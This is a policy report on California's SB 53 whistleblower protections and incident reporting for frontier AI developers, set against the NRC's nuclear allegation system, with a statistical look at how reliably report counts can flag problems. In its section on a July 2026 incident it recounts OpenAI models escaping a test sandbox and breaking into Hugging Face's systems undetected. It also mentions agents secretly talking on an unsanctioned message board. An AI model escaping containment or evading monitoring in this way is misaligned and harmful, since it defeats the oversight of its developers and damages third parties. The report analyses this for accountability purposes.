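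The last kind excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. The law's whistleblower rules use a slightly wider version of the list, which also includes theft of weights that results in property damage.

The second list determines who is a *covered employee*, defined as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI notes that everyone who works on information security is in some sense responsible for preventing the theft of weights, so a broad reading could cover a substantial share of the company. A narrow reading could cover only the safety team members who work on catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide between them. Neither reading covers contractors.

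### What happens when an employee raises a concern

Suppose a researcher tests whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon and finds that its safeguards are easy to bypass. Her employer, a large frontier developer, promised in its published safety framework to fix such weaknesses before releasing a model, but it releases this one anyway.

The company must already have given her clear notice of her rights. It can do this by keeping a notice posted in the workplace and giving equivalent notice to new and remote staff, or by sending every covered employee a written notice each year and making sure they acknowledge it.

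The law protects her if she has *reasonable cause to believe* either that the company's activities create a catastrophic risk that poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, or that the company has violated SB 53's transparency rules. Large developers must follow their own published frameworks, so her concern qualifies on both grounds. She does not have to prove either belief.

She can tell the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. Like a nuclear worker, she can go to the government without telling her managers first. She can use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. The company may not use a contract or policy to stop her from making these reports. However, the law does not expressly protect her if she goes to the public, even when the danger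 is imminent.

A colleague who is not a covered employee has narrower rights. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, so it would protect the colleague for reporting the broken promise in the framework but not for reporting a danger that involved no violation.

The researcher can also report anonymously through the internal channel that large developers must provide. The company must then update her monthly on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing in a report. Directors who see all of a quarter's reports together have a better chance of noticing a pattern than the staff at Davis-Besse, who examined each complaint separately. But directors may not see concerns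 that employees took to their managers.

LawAI identifies two weaknesses in the channel. First, an employee can use it with only a good-faith belief that there is a danger or violation, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. Someone with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished them. Second, the law does not expressly forbid companies from trying to identify who made a report. If only a few people may use the channel, a detailed technical report could easily reveal its author.

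An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in what the company did to her. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons without the report. A court can award her legal fees if she wins.

The court can also order temporary protection while the case continues, and an appeal by the company does not suspend the order. The court has to consider the chilling effect on other covered employees when deciding whether to grant this protection. The holding periods the NRC proposed in 1997 had a similar purpose.

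Lawyers and researchers disagree about what an employee who wins a retaliation case could recover. Sophie Luskin, a technology policy researcher at Princeton, objects in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) that SB 53 does not specify back pay or damages. LawAI expects a successful employee to be entitled to damages, and SB 53 preserves the remedies available under other state laws. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which would hardly deter a company with revenue above $500 million.

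### Where the reports go

| Type of report | Who receives it | What SB 53 requires outsiders to be told |
|---|---|---|
| Concern raised with a manager | The company | Nothing |
| Report through the anonymous channel | The company, with quarterly briefings for officers and directors | Nothing |
| Covered employee's report to a federal authority | That authority | Nothing |
| Covered employee's report to the Attorney General | The Attorney General | Anonymised, aggregated information each year |
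| Developer's report of a critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised, aggregated information each year |
| Large developer's summary of risks from using its models internally | The Office of Emergency Services | Nothing |

Internal reports stay in the company, which does not have to tell the state how many it received, publish the number or keep the reports for a set period. It would therefore be difficult in California to compare internal with external reports, as the NRC suggests nuclear companies do. The developer would have the internal number and the Attorney General the external one, but neither has to share its number with the other.

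From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce a yearly report for the Legislature and the Governor. It must contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the reports from covered employees that the Attorney General has reviewed since the previous edition. The Legislature did not specify what this information should include. A total broken down by subject and outcome would satisfy the requirement, but so might a general description with hardly any numbers. The Attorney General must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, an employee's confidentiality, public safety or national security.

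The developers' names will probably be missing as well. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for lawmakers shortly before they passed the bill, explains that the public summaries will not reveal which developer a report concerns. Readers would therefore not know whether ten reports came from one company or five. Journalists and researchers cannot use the California Public Records Act to get the originals, because employees' reports are exempt from it. The Attorney General may pass the reports to the Legislature, the Governor, state agencies or the federal government, but must first strongly consider the risks of doing so.

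The yearly report will also leave out many concerns that reach people outside a company. Suppose five people at one developer each take a concern outside during 2026:

- a covered employee calls the Attorney General's hotline about a dangerous model;
- an engineer who is not a covered employee tells the Attorney General that the company has made a false public statement about its safety measures;
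- a contractor tells the Attorney General about an alarming test result;
- a covered employee goes to a federal agency;
- a covered employee writes to the Attorney General in late December, and staff review the letter after finishing the first yearly report.

Only the hotline call appears to belong in the first edition, and even that is uncertain. According to the committee, the Attorney General must refer hotline calls to the appropriate government authority, but SB 53 does not specify whether a call that staff pass on counts as one they have reviewed. Staff also may not be able to tell whether anonymous callers are covered employees. The NRC handles this problem by assuming that anonymous people work at the plant. California will need its own rule, and if it later changes that rule, the total could rise or fall without any change at the companies.

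Neither the Attorney General nor the Office of Emergency Services appears to have published any figures early. Their first reports may come out after 1 January, because they only have to start reporting yearly from that date. The Department of Technology, by contrast, must submit its recommendations "on or before" 1 January.

### Incidents that developers report

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days of discovering it, whether or not any employee has complained. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. On the OES form, the developer gives the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model.

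Members of the public can report incidents too. OES must review the developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Its yearly summary covers only the incidents it has reviewed. Large developers also send OES a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

A large developer that fails to report an incident can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million, which only the Attorney General can seek. The penalty provision does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they have the same duty to report.

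The number of incident reports depends on both what happened and how each company interprets the definition of an incident. The definition is also narrow. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack. Losing control of a model is reportable only if it causes death or injury, and a cyberattack only if it reaches the threshold for catastrophic harm. The official total could therefore be zero even in a year when a model broke into another company's systems.

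Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that the narrower law had been a mistake. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, 2026). In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend by 16 November whether to expand incident reporting, among other measures. As of 17 November, the agencies had not made their recommendations public (Moses, 2026). A wider definition of an incident would probably produce more reports, so any increase in the year it took effect would be weak evidence of a change in safety.

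The state could learn more by comparing the two sets of reports. Failing to report a critical safety incident violates SB 53, and any employee can report that failure. If employees told the Attorney General about incidents that OES had never heard of, the state would have evidence that a developer was hiding them. No one else could make that comparison from two separate summaries without company names. LawAI recommends that the two offices work closely together.

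### How California's system compares with the NRC's

| | NRC allegation program | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Anyone, including contractors and anonymous callers | Any employee can report a violation of the law, but only covered employees have protection for reporting a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Contractors have no protection |
| Scope | Any impropriety or inadequacy in an activity the NRC regulates, however minor | Dangers from catastrophic risk, and violations of SB 53's transparency rules |
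| Who investigates | NRC inspectors and investigators, or the company at the NRC's request | The company, for internal reports. The Attorney General reviews external ones and may refer them to another authority |
| Reply to the person who reported | Letters from the NRC at the start and end of the case | Monthly updates from large developers on internal reports. No required reply from the Attorney General |
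| Published figures | Yearly numbers for each reactor site | One set of anonymised, aggregated information for all developers |
| Follow-up power | Inspections, chilling effect letters, orders, fines and loss of licence | Lawsuits by the Attorney General against large developers for up to $1 million per violation. No clear power over a danger that breaks no law |

A typical reactor site has about three onsite allegations a year, even though the NRC accepts minor concerns. SB 53 excludes nearly all minor concerns unless they involve violations of the transparency rules, so the state may receive very few reports even in a year when employees are worried.

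The difference in follow-up power matters even more for how the state can use the reports. When allegations at Saint Lucie rose, the NRC could send a team to interview the operators. SB 53 gives neither the Attorney General nor OES inspectors who can enter a developer's office and question its staff. The Attorney General can sue over a violation, but employees' fear of raising concerns does not in itself violate SB 53. California also has no equivalent of the NRC's chilling effect letters.

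SB 53 has one advantage over the nuclear system. It makes the monthly updates and quarterly briefings legal duties, whereas the NRC sets out many of its expectations for companies' own concerns programs in a policy statement and guidance. If a developer has followed the law, its directors cannot easily claim that they never heard about a concern.

### Arguments about the law's limits

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected contractors and board members as well as employees. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 narrowed the protected group to covered employees. Wiener's office would not tell the San Francisco Public Press who had requested the changes. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, had backed an early draft and called the narrower definition "concerning". Critics have good reason to object to the removal of contractors, because developers often hire them to test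 models for dangerous behaviour and they may be the first to notice a problem.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, defended the compromise, telling the Public Press that if too many people qualified, more of them might use the protections unfairly against companies. Encode also took developers' worries about trade secrets seriously. LawAI mentions another argument for the narrower group, which is that the people who manage these risks are probably best placed to judge them, so their reports should be better informed.

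Defenders can also point out that every employee may report a violation, and that SB 53 created many new violations to report. Before it passed, a developer that ignored its own safety framework might have broken no law. LawAI considers this change the law's major success. This is a fairly strong defence of the law's protection for employees, but it does not help anyone who wants to use the yearly figures, because the Attorney General only has to include reports from covered employees.

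Critics also consider the threshold for harm too high. LawAI notes that the threshold, taken literally, would exclude a risk of 49 deaths, whereas New York's whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. Because the harm must come from a single incident, the threshold would also exclude a model likely to kill hundreds of people in separate incidents over several months. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, said that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a particular risk would cause so much damage.

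SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees who report a danger from catastrophic risk, which can exist before any harm occurs. According to the Public Press, employees usually have protection only after someone has been hurt. That applies to most critical safety incidents, but not to these reports. Employees also need only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, not proof of what would happen, contrary to Rosenberg's suggestion. An employee who can't tell whether a flaw could injure 20 people or 200 may still decide that reporting it is not worth the risk.

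Wiener called it a bold step to protect reports about practices that may break no law. Such protection was new to California's general whistleblower rules, but federal laws for aviation, cars and railways already provided it, and they also cover contractors. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025)*, which Newsom had commissioned from academics and policy experts, also suggested considering protection for good-faith reports about risks that violate no law.

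The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations told the committee that existing law was already robust and that SB 53 rewrote it for a single industry. They also thought the phrase "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective, especially in research, where experts may disagree about what is risky. Anthropic supported the bill, including its whistleblower rules, and argued that common transparency requirements would stop competition from pushing developers to disclose less.

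Luskin and LawAI both criticise the lack of confidentiality for people who report to the state, but callers to the state hotline have some protection. The committee notes that the Attorney General's office must keep the identities of the caller and the employer confidential during its initial review of a call. SB 53 expressly allows covered employees to use this hotline. The law contains no similar guarantee for people who write to the Attorney General directly, or for callers after the initial review.

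The state's ability to understand the reports may be a more serious problem. It takes specialists to evaluate a claim that a model can help make a pathogen or that it deceived its developer. Without them, the Attorney General could report how many concerns the office received but not how many were true. LawAI urges both state offices to acquire that expertise. It also warns that OES lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour.

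Supporters see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on implementing SB 53, calls the law a critical first step but says California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems. The state still has to decide how to sort information about incidents. One of the report's contributors has since joined OES, so the office has begun to hire people who know the subject. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, find the protections inadequate as written but argue that the state could improve them considerably by how it interprets the law. A broad reading of "covered employee" would also add reports to the yearly figures.

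### What other laws would let a regulator count

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency and incident reporting for the most advanced AI models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A developer may have to report one event in several states, so adding the states' totals could count it more than once.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The version that first reached her gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and had its own protections for employees and contractors. The San Francisco Public Press reports that New York will rely on its existing whistleblower law instead of those protections. That law covers contractors and any "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", so it protects a much wider range of concerns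 than SB 53. But it applies to every industry, so officials would have to separate reports about AI from all the others to count them.

The European Union's AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblowing directive to reports of violations, and the European Commission's AI Office has its own online channel for such reports. The directive requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and normally to reply within three months. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* presents these deadlines as good practice. The directive also asks EU countries for yearly statistics on the reports their authorities receive, the resulting investigations and the outcomes, where these are available centrally. California's law does not specify that outcomes be reported. However, the European figures are national totals across many subjects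 and would not show whether concerns were increasing at one AI developer.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. It would not require a minimum number of casualties. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls it the strongest of the federal proposals. In June 2026 two senators offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections. All three were still proposals in August.

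These protections would probably encourage more people to report, and to report before a danger became catastrophic. But to produce figures comparable to the NRC's, a federal agency would still have to receive the reports, record which company each one concerned, and check whether it was true. LawAI notes that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

Other federal proposals could interrupt California's yearly reports soon after they begin. A House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also override them and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). If Congress passed such a bill without replacing the yearly reports, California might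 publish only one or two, too few to show a trend.

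## What can already be observed about raising concerns at AI developers

Until California publishes its first yearly figures, outsiders can study AI developers' reporting policies, independent ratings, and the complaints and warnings that employees have made public.

### Company policies

By June 2026, only two of nine leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had published a whistleblowing policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades that the nonprofit issues twice a year. Anthropic had not published one as of November 2025 (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

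OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It distinguishes misconduct, such as fraud or a deliberate breach of a safety rule, from "AI safety concerns", such as a weak safeguard or a gap in testing. People can report either kind anonymously through the Integrity Line. The compliance team runs the line and can send questions back without learning the identity of the person reporting.

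OpenAI handles misconduct reports and safety concerns differently. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, and an investigator then tries to establish whether someone broke a law or company rule. For a safety concern, the compliance team and technical experts check whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. They can take the concern to senior leaders or the board's safety committee, but under the policy their review is not a formal investigation.

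This is a reasonable way to handle disagreements between experts, but it may not produce a finding on whether the employee was right. OpenAI could count these concerns, but it might not be able to calculate the share that proved correct, which the NRC can do for allegations.

Anthropic's rules are narrower. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic promises staff an anonymous way to report breaches of that framework. They can report to the responsible scaling officer, who implements the framework, or to an executive who does not answer to that officer. If the report is about the officer, a board member must be among the recipients. AIWI points out that Anthropic's published procedure for these reports is not a complete whistleblowing policy, because unpublished rules cover other misconduct. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* also lists an emergency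 alert system and a forum where staff can suggest safety improvements.

Less is public about the other three companies in the table, and most of it comes from their codes of conduct and answers to the Future of Life Institute's questionnaires. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and xAI did not answer that year's questionnaire, so its row describes the position in late 2025. Google DeepMind's row also relies mainly on its 2025 answers.

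| Company | People covered | Anonymous reports | Who receives or reviews safety concerns | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Employees, contractors and others providing services | Yes, with two-way messages | Compliance team and technical experts | Forbidden, including for reports to authorities |
| Anthropic | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners | Yes | Responsible scaling officer or another executive | Forbidden |
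| Google DeepMind | Current and former employees, contractors, suppliers and research partners | Yes, with technical protection | Legal department, human resources or an outside party | Forbidden, with specific examples |
| Meta | All Meta personnel | Yes | Under a planned procedure, a governance team, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk | Forbidden |
| xAI | Not specified | Yes, but with no technical protection specified | Managers, legal department or human resources | Forbidden, but without specific examples |

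OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that their investigators could examine senior managers and hire outside experts without anyone's approval. Outsiders cannot check these claims. Meta's planned procedure would send reports to the chief AI officer, even though some concerns may be about that officer's own decisions.

The companies also differ on public criticism. Anthropic promises that its contracts will not stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI lists leaks to the media as misconduct, and its policy discusses protection for public disclosures only in an appendix for the European Union. OpenAI told the institute that it fully protects people who report externally, but it mentioned only government agencies in its explanatory note.

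AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged that the January revision at least partly addressed eight of the group's 13 recommendations. But the policy does not commit OpenAI to the monthly updates to whistleblowers or the quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires, though OpenAI may provide them anyway. The policy also opens the anonymous line to everyone, not just covered employees. This is good for staff, but it means OpenAI's internal total would include people whom the Attorney General's figures leave out.

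AIWI advises employees to see a lawyer before raising a serious concern internally, partly because a company's promises may not be legally enforceable. It cites research finding that people who reported internally account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure does not show that internal reporting is riskier than going to a regulator, because if more than 90% of whistleblowers start inside the company, they would make up most of the cases even if both routes were equally risky.

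None of the five companies appears to publish the number of concerns its staff raise. The institute cites Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as large companies that are more open, including by publishing yearly whistleblowing statistics. Microsoft also develops AI, but a company-wide total would mix concerns about AI with all other complaints.

Anthropic promises to document each report of a breach of its framework and to update its board every quarter on all of them, including those it could not substantiate. It should therefore have a count of reports that it could publish. It says it may notify the public of a substantiated report that involves a material safety risk, but it does not promise to.

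Drew suggested in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that OpenAI's revised policy could pressure other companies to follow. By June, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI still had not published a full policy.

### What outside ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute rates companies on how much of their whistleblowing policy is public, how good the policy is, and how they have treated people who spoke up. To rate the policy's quality, its staff score 29 items from 0 to 10, drawing on international standards and adding items specific to AI. Outside experts from a panel of seven then review the evidence and grade each company's governance, which also includes matters such as its legal structure. The table compares the latest policy scores with those in the previous edition (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

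| Company | Policy score, late 2025 | Policy score, July 2026 | Governance grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | B |
| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 5.6 | C− |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | C |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | D+ |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.5 | 0.5 | D− |
| Mistral | Not rated | 0.5 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0.0 | F |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0.0 | F |

A company receives zero for any item on which the institute has no information, so the scores partly measure how much the company discloses. Meta's score more than doubled after it answered the questionnaire, which it had not done for the previous edition. Its score for AI-specific protections rose from 0 to 8, although Meta told the institute that it was still developing its procedure for reporting AI risks.

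The differences between the top three companies are too small to mean much. In July the institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy describes this feature and the company scored 10 for it in the previous edition. Restoring the 10 would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6, level with Google DeepMind's. Similarly, Google DeepMind said in 2025 that it acknowledges reports within seven days, but it received zero for that item in both editions.

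For the third rating, the institute looks at known whistleblowing cases, secrecy agreements, leaks, safety-related departures and what leaders say about dissent. The reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, for example, but the reviewers criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticise their employer.

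The institute's standard of good practice includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. That threshold is low for a hazardous industry. A developer could meet it with 30% of its staff afraid or unsure, whereas 7% were afraid at Davis-Besse in 2003.

The institute also treats a lack of public leaks as a good sign, because it may mean that the company resolves problems internally. But frightened employees do not leak much either. The reviewers disagreed about DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, where no whistleblowing cases are publicly known. Some gave credit for the lack of reported retaliation, while others thought there was little to evaluate. Lochbaum's Plant Y, which had no allegations, presents the same problem.

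Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risks and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly. These objections matter more for the overall grades than for simple questions like whether a company has published its policy.

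A narrower study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The governance section of the criteria includes risk culture. Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%.

The median governance score among the 12 companies was 20%, but a company that combined the best practices found in the group would have scored 75%. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive with special responsibility for risk, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. A risk executive and an internal audit team could both matter to an employee whose concern is about the managers who would normally handle it.

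Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a commitment appears in a framework, not how good it is, and warned that companies may not do what they have written. A developer could therefore score well while its managers punish staff for raising concerns, or score badly even if staff raise them freely.

### Employees who went public

On 4 June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter called *Right to Warn*, TechRepublic reported. According to Whistleblower Network News, they asked for anonymous channels to company boards and regulators, a culture of open criticism, and an end to retaliation against people who go public. Two months earlier, OpenAI had opened its Integrity Line, which gave employees an anonymous way to reach the company, but the signatories also wanted a way to reach regulators.

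The next month, the Washington Post obtained a letter that whistleblowers had sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's employment and exit agreements. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, the whistleblowers alleged that the agreements could penalise employees for taking concerns to federal regulators and required employees to give up their right to whistleblower rewards. Officials could check these claims by reading the contracts, which makes them easier to verify than a claim that people are afraid.

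OpenAI has since said that its confidentiality clauses exempt reports to regulators. It told the Future of Life Institute that it uses non-disparagement clauses only when the company and the employee both agree not to criticise each other. In July 2024, Anthropic publicly renounced such clauses in severance agreements.

The institute's July 2026 index lists more recent cases, drawn mainly from press reports. Some involve ordinary workplace misconduct rather than AI.

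| Company | What happened | Status of the claim | Company's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Fired an executive in January 2026 after she opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT | Nobody has established that her opposition was the reason | Gave sexual discrimination as the reason |
| Google DeepMind | An engineer who had protested against military AI work for Israel brought an unfair dismissal claim in Britain | Disputed | Denies firing him for his opinions |
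| Google | A sales employee claimed retaliation for reporting a manager, whom Google later dismissed for gross misconduct | A judge rejected all her claims | Made her redundant in a normal restructuring |
| Google | A former director sued in November 2025, claiming retaliation for reporting his supervisor's misconduct | Allegation | Had not commented |
| Meta | An arbitrator barred former director Sarah Wynn-Williams from promoting her memoir about the company | The ruling is documented | She broke a non-disparagement agreement |
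| xAI | Insiders leaked documents in July 2025 about a project that asked more than 200 employees to film their faces to train an AI model | The press obtained the documents | Had not commented by late 2025 |

Google has three of the six cases, and Anthropic has none. These counts don't show that Google's staff are the most afraid, because Google is a much larger company, one of the three claims failed, and two had nothing to do with AI. The list also stops at the beginning of June 2026 and leaves out anyone who complained without attracting attention.

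A government lawsuit can also allege that staff gave warnings but provide no documentation of them. When Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, the state's attorney general said the company had suppressed internal safety warnings, according to Fortune (2026). In the complaint, however, the Florida Attorney General claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. Everything else is "upon information and belief", which means the state believes it but does not claim to know it first-hand. The lawsuit alone is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI's staff told their managers.

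### Why public warnings are a poor count

Public cases are so rare that chance can make one company look much worse than another. Suppose each of nine developers averages one public case a year, and all nine have the same safety culture. In a given year, each company has about an 8% chance of three or more cases, and the chance that at least one of the nine does is about 53%. A policy of investigating every company with three or more cases would often single out companies whose counts were high only by chance.

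It is also unclear what to count. *Right to Warn* could count as one warning, one per company involved, or one per signatory. These choices hardly matter when a regulator receives hundreds of allegations, but they can decide the result with only six cases.

Warnings also tend to come late. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern at technology companies in which executives support a safety team at first, then lose interest and gradually cut its funding, and some of its members then go to the press. If that account is right, managers' priorities have changed long before the public hears about it. The article is a journalist's interpretation of a few prominent cases and does not measure how often this happens.

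Journalists also influence which warnings become public, and they have more reason to write about ChatGPT than about a company few readers know. An employee with a technical concern may struggle to interest a newspaper, while a dispute involving a famous executive gets coverage even if the danger is minor.

Employees' finances can affect whether they speak out. Transformer notes that most of OpenAI's staff are employed at will, so the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason, and they could then lose lucrative future payouts. Someone who has already sold a large shareholding has less to lose. If several employees spoke out soon after a share sale, the cause could be their new financial independence rather than a decline in safety. Before a stock market listing, employees could stay quiet even if safety had declined, because they might have the most to lose then.

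### The break-in at Hugging Face

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and officials from other states wrote to the company. They said that an AI agent had exploited a software flaw to escape its test and reach the internet, and that the intrusion lasted several days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that more than one model took part.

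OpenAI's officials were "caught unawares", according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), and the company did not notice the attack until well after the threat was over. In August it said it would slow development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems. California sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

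The public evidence does not show whether any employee had raised a concern beforehand. The officials' surprise suggests that no clear warning had reached them, but a warning could have stopped with a lower-level manager. California's claim that the attack was foreseeable is about what OpenAI should have expected, so it can be true even if nobody at the company saw the danger.

A company that did not know about the attack could hardly have received staff reports of it. Any useful warning would have come earlier, for instance about poor monitoring or weak barriers between the test and the internet. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. If an employee had seen that board before the attack, what they did next would show a lot about how the company handled concerns.

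If nobody noticed the weakness, the company needed better testing or expertise. If someone noticed but kept quiet, the company needed to find out whether they were afraid or thought that reporting was pointless. In both cases, the count of reports would be zero. If someone did report it, as the employee at Davis-Besse reported the acid in 1996, the count would be at least one, and the failure would be in how managers handled the report.

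To tell these possibilities apart, an investigator would need:

- every concern that employees or contractors raised about the isolation and monitoring of such tests, with its date, the person who received it and the decision that followed;
- similar concerns about tests that ended without an incident;
- confidential interviews with the people who designed, ran and monitored the test, including those who have left.

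The Integrity Line's records would not be enough to establish whether staff had raised concerns. OpenAI's policy encourages staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary research and product discussions first, so an early warning might exist only in a chat message, a code review or meeting notes. An investigator who found no reports on the anonymous line could wrongly conclude that no one had spoken up.

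The concerns about uneventful tests matter because a single warning can look decisive in hindsight. If staff had raised 200 similar concerns in a year and only one test led to a break-in, managers would have found it harder to pick out the important one than if they had received only two. A large number of concerns could also show a general weakness in the testing program that managers should have addressed.

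Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* reports that a coalition of 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI in August to preserve its documents, so some of this evidence may survive. The Future of Life Institute gave all nine developers zero on whether they have a clear policy for how long they keep whistleblower reports, though some may have an internal policy that they did not disclose. If a company deletes its reports after a few months, an investigator who arrives a year later cannot tell whether staff ever gave a warning.

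## The nuclear screening rule tried on AI developers

Investigators can search OpenAI's files for early warnings because they already know which incident to look into. A regulator that wanted to act before an incident would need a way to decide when the number of concerns at a company is unusual. The NRC has a rule for this at nuclear plants, and basic probability gives a rough estimate of how often it errs.

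### How often the rule errs at a nuclear plant

The NRC looks more closely at a two-reactor plant that receives more than three times the median number of onsite allegations, which in recent years has meant more than nine. If a healthy plant averages three allegations a year and people report independently of one another, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of any particular yearly count. The table also includes the NRC's limit for one-reactor plants, which is lower and is exceeded at seven allegations.

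| True average per year | Chance of 10 or more | Chance of 7 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 6 | 8% | 39% |
| 9 | 41% | 79% |
| 12 | 76% | 95% |

At the two-reactor limit, the rule gives few false alarms but misses most moderate declines. A healthy plant would almost never attract attention by chance, but a plant whose true rate had doubled would exceed the limit in only about 8% of years, with about a 35% chance of doing so at least once in five years.

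The assumption that people report independently is doubtful. At Saint Lucie in 2024, 80% of the allegations from contractors coincided with maintenance shutdowns, according to the NRC. At River Bend, a single mistake about site access led to several allegations.

The NRC's site figures allow a rough check. Twenty operating sites, not counting the new reactors at Vogtle, had at least one onsite allegation in every year from 2022 to 2025 and in the first half of 2026. From 2022 to 2025, their yearly counts varied about twice as much as independent reports at a steady rate would. Nearly all the excess came from Saint Lucie, South Texas, Quad Cities and River Bend, and counts at the other 16 sites varied about as much as the Poisson distribution predicts. Removing the most variable sites always makes the rest look steadier, so the close fit at those 16 is only weak support for using the formula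 at ordinary plants.

Clustered reports make false alarms more common. Suppose each event at a plant prompts two people to report it, and such events average 1.5 a year. The plant still averages three allegations a year, but it receives ten or more in about 1.9% of years instead of 0.1%. Fifty-four such plants would produce about one false alarm a year, compared with one every 17 years if reports were independent. The NRC's record is closer to one a year. Apart from Vogtle, it flagged four or five sites between 2020 and 2024 without confirming that any group there was chilled.

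### Five developers with three reports each

Suppose there are five AI developers and each can expect three external reports a year. These numbers are invented, since nobody has published real ones. The expected total is 15. If one developer's rate triples to nine, the expected total rises to 21. But even if no developer's rate changed, the total would reach 21 or more by chance in about 8% of years. Someone who saw only the total could not be confident that any developer's rate had changed.

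Separate figures for each company would be more informative. If the regulator flagged any company with nine or more reports, the chance of a false alarm among five developers whose reporting rates had not changed would be just under 2%. To keep false alarms equally rare using only the total, the regulator would have to set the threshold at 24 reports. It would then detect the tripled rate in about 28% of years, compared with about 54% using the threshold of nine per company.

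The total can also hide changes in opposite directions. If one developer's reports triple to nine while staff at two others stop reporting, the expected total is still 15. Someone looking only at the total would have no reason to question any of the three companies, although all three would deserve questions.

SB 53 requires only combined figures, so outsiders may never see more than the total. But the Attorney General's staff will normally know which company a report is about, so they could compare the companies privately without a change in the law.

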